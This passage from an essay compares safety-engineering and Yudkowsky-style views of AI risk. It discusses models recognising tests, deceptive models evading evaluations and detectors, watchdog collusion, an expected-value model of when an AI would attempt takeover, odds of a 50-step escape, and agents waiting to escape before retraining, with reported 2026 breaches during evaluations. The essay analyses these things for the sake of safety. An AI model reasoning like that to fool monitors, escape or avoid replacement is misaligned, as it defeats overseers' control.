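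But the tests may be so similar that the model has a 95% chance of recognising all of them and a 5% chance of recognising none. Then a hundred passes reduce the suspicion only to about 19%. The variety of the tests matters more than their number, as it does with layers of protection that fail together.

A more careful deceiver would behave well unless it was sure that nobody was testing it, so it would pass even varied tests. But it would also have to behave well in much of its ordinary work. Developers can exploit this by making tests and real tasks hard to tell apart.

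The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models behave differently in some tasks that they recognise as tests. They may have learned in training that artificial-looking tasks call for a certain kind of answer, so the finding does not prove that they are plotting. Whatever the reason, a good test result is weaker evidence about behaviour in real use than it would be if models could not recognise tests.

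Hendrycks and Mazeika listed deception among their hazards, noting that training often rewards it and that more intelligent agents are better at it. They hoped that monitoring tools might one day detect it. At Three Mile Island, a second, better indicator for the valve would have helped, because the faulty one could not have interfered with it. A deceptive model would try to make all the indicators agree, so developers need at least one that the model cannot influence.

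One candidate is a detector that reads the model's activations. Yudkowsky warns that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Researchers have seen something similar in models whose chain of thought they monitored. His warning is a reason to keep some detectors out of training and use them only for checking.

### Treating the system as an opponent

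Hendrycks and Mazeika drew on both safety engineering, which mostly deals with faults, and security engineering, which deals with opponents. They defined a *threat* as a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability, and they counted power-seeking among the hazards of advanced AI because power helps an agent achieve most goals. The objection that a reactor, unlike an intelligent agent, has no plans therefore applies more to their nuclear examples than to their whole approach.

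Security engineers seldom have proof that a defence will work. Hendrycks and Woodside gave the example of RSA, an encryption method that protects much of the internet although nobody has proved it unbreakable. Defenders try to make attacks take more effort and money than they are worth.

Whether this would deter an AI system depends on what it has to lose. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100, getting caught at 0, and continuing to obey at 30. It will attempt a takeover only if it thinks its chance of success is above 30%. Safeguards that reduce the chance from 40% to 20% would prevent the attempt without making success impossible. But the same safeguards would not deter a more capable successor with the same values if its chance of success were 40% again.

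Defences have to improve along with the systems they guard against. Hendrycks and Woodside criticised researchers who imagine an attacker of unlimited ability but hold the defence fixed. They thought the gap between attack and defence mattered more than the attacker's ability alone. For example, many companies pursue profit relentlessly, but in many societies they do not hire killers to remove competitors, because governments would intervene. Similarly, AI watchdogs, lie detectors and filters for power-seeking actions could restrain an AI agent.

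Hendrycks and Woodside also replied to the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who observed that people have been writing tax law for 6,000 years and companies still find loopholes. They answered that tax law consists of precise rules, whereas criminal courts also use standards such as "reasonable", which a judge has to interpret. A murderer rarely escapes punishment through a loophole in the definition of murder. Neural networks might be able to apply such standards to other AI systems. Hendrycks and Woodside admitted that the argument works only if the offender is not too much more intelligent than the judge.

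Woodside and Hendrycks similarly conceded that nobody should expect watchdogs to restrain a system far more intelligent than all the others, so the field must avoid ever having one. That is a demanding condition, and a watchdog cannot enforce it alone. They also expected general progress to make AI systems more inclined to seek power, because seeking power becomes a more workable strategy as systems improve.

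A comment on the fourth post objected that watchdogs are also AI systems that somebody has to align. The problem is smaller than aligning the agent, because a watchdog can be much simpler. A program that blocks unfamiliar network connections, for example, needs no goals beyond that task. But a simple watchdog will miss more of what a sophisticated agent does, and a more sophisticated one might collude with the agent. Yudkowsky expects very intelligent systems to cooperate against people, for instance by agreeing to share whatever they gain. Hendrycks and Woodside considered such collusion a more serious problem than an imbalance between attack and defence, and hoped that research on honest AI would make it less likely.

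The break-in at Hugging Face provides some evidence on both sides. OpenAI's agents coordinated although no one had designed them to. But they were agents under test communicating with one another, which is different from a monitor agreeing to ignore an agent's misbehavior. If OpenAI is right that its new monitoring would have raised the alarm in time, watchdogs can still be useful against current agents.

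### One problem on which the others depend

Safety engineers spread their effort over many factors, but Yudkowsky thinks nearly all the work called AI safety misses the main problem, which is that nobody knows how to give a system a particular goal, as opposed to behaviour that scores well in training. He compares training to evolution, which selected our ancestors strictly for having surviving descendants but produced people who want many other things and who invented contraception.

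He suspects that researchers choose problems that let them appear to succeed and publish a paper. He thinks an extra billion dollars for the field would buy mostly noise. The safety benchmarks that turned out to measure general ability make his suspicion harder to dismiss.

Hendrycks and Woodside's model of multiplying factors supports him. Suppose a good outcome requires a working alignment method, which has a 1% chance of existing in time, and three favourable conditions in companies and governments, each with a 50% chance. The overall chance is about 0.1%. Raising all three conditions to 90% would increase it to only 0.7%, while raising the chance of a working method to 20% would increase it to 2.5%.

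This calculation assumes that developers will go ahead without a working method. A company with a good safety culture, or a government with firm rules, might notice that no method exists and stop. The organisational factors would then provide a second way to survive, instead of only multiplying the probability of the first. They also affect whether anyone pays for work on the hard problem and whether a company adopts a solution if somebody finds one.

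Yudkowsky replies that chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so if the leading developers hold back, others will reach the same point later. He dismisses deliberately weak systems for the same reason. A sponge is safe, he says, but building one does not stop another company from building something dangerous six months later. This is a serious objection to Leveson's preference for removing the hazard, because a careful developer can remove it only from its own products.

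Yudkowsky blames the danger partly on a shortage of time and retries, so his own argument implies that a delay would help somewhat. However, he adds that humanity would be in great danger even with unlimited time if it had only one attempt.

Hendrycks and Woodside objected to starting from an imagined superintelligence because researchers then get almost no feedback on whether they are making progress. Yudkowsky's list does not remove this difficulty, and he himself complains that the field cannot recognise real progress. Empirical researchers may be measuring the wrong thing, but theorists may have no measurements to check their work against. *Pragmatic AI Safety* leaves room for both kinds of work, so much of this dispute is about how to divide people and money between them.

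Yudkowsky sounds like a safety engineer when he complains that companies trying to build very advanced AI put less effort into finding flaws in their plans than engineers put into checking an ordinary bridge. He wants that diligence too, but doubts it would be enough.

### Warnings, weaker systems and sudden gains

The two sides would give much the same advice if they agreed on whether smaller incidents will come before a catastrophe, whether lessons from weaker systems will hold for stronger ones, and whether AI abilities will grow gradually.

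The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that some warnings come before a catastrophe. Models from two leading companies breached real organisations during evaluations. Humanity was never in danger, and both companies then changed how they worked. The incidents contradict the view that there would be no visible trouble beforehand, but they are consistent with Yudkowsky's position, since he had allowed that people could learn from weaker systems.

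A warning also has to reach somebody who will act on it, and at OpenAI the early signs did not. Safeguards can hide warnings too. If filters stop every small incident, the first one to get past them may involve a far more capable system. Developers can reduce this problem by investigating each blocked attempt as a near miss, as aviation investigators do with incidents in which nobody was hurt.

It is less clear whether lessons from weaker models carry over to more capable ones. At least one method has remained useful, as developers still rely on human feedback even though models have become much more capable since researchers introduced it. But the problem of models recognising tests has grown with their ability, which fits MIRI's warning that some dangers appear only in stronger systems or return after they are first fixed.

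Yudkowsky offers a rough guess at how many dangers are still hidden. If we know nothing about the order in which alignment problems appear, we might place deliberate deception near the middle, so about half of the problems would appear only after it. But deception could equally be one of the last.

Researchers can try to produce, in a laboratory, a problem they expect in future AI systems. Yudkowsky grants that this helps if they foresee the right problems, reproduce them, and find solutions that still work on stronger systems. Evan Hubinger and colleagues produced one such problem in their backdoor experiment, which gave a useful warning but no solution that could be applied to stronger systems.

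Yudkowsky also expects that sudden gains in ability will break many safeguards at about the same time. His evidence is human history, in which technology advanced very quickly after a long period of slow change, though he acknowledges that this is a single case. The evidence from language models is more mixed, since some apparent leaps become gradual when researchers give answers partial credit. OpenAI also saw Astra's "Critical" cyber ability coming early enough to slow some of its work.

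Gradual progress can still produce a rapid change in danger. Suppose an escape requires 50 steps and a model has the same independent chance of getting each one right.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the escape |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |

If agents try to escape when their chance of success is at the lowest of these levels, about five in a thousand attempts will succeed, and investigators can study the other 995. But if agents wait until they will probably succeed, investigators may see no attempts until the chance is above one half. How much warning people get therefore depends on how long agents wait as well as on the pace of progress.

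Waiting is risky for an agent too, because its developer may retrain or replace it before its chance comes, so even a calculating agent has some reason to act early. The agents in the 2026 incidents did act early, but we cannot infer from them how many others might be waiting, since an agent that waits leaves nothing to investigate.
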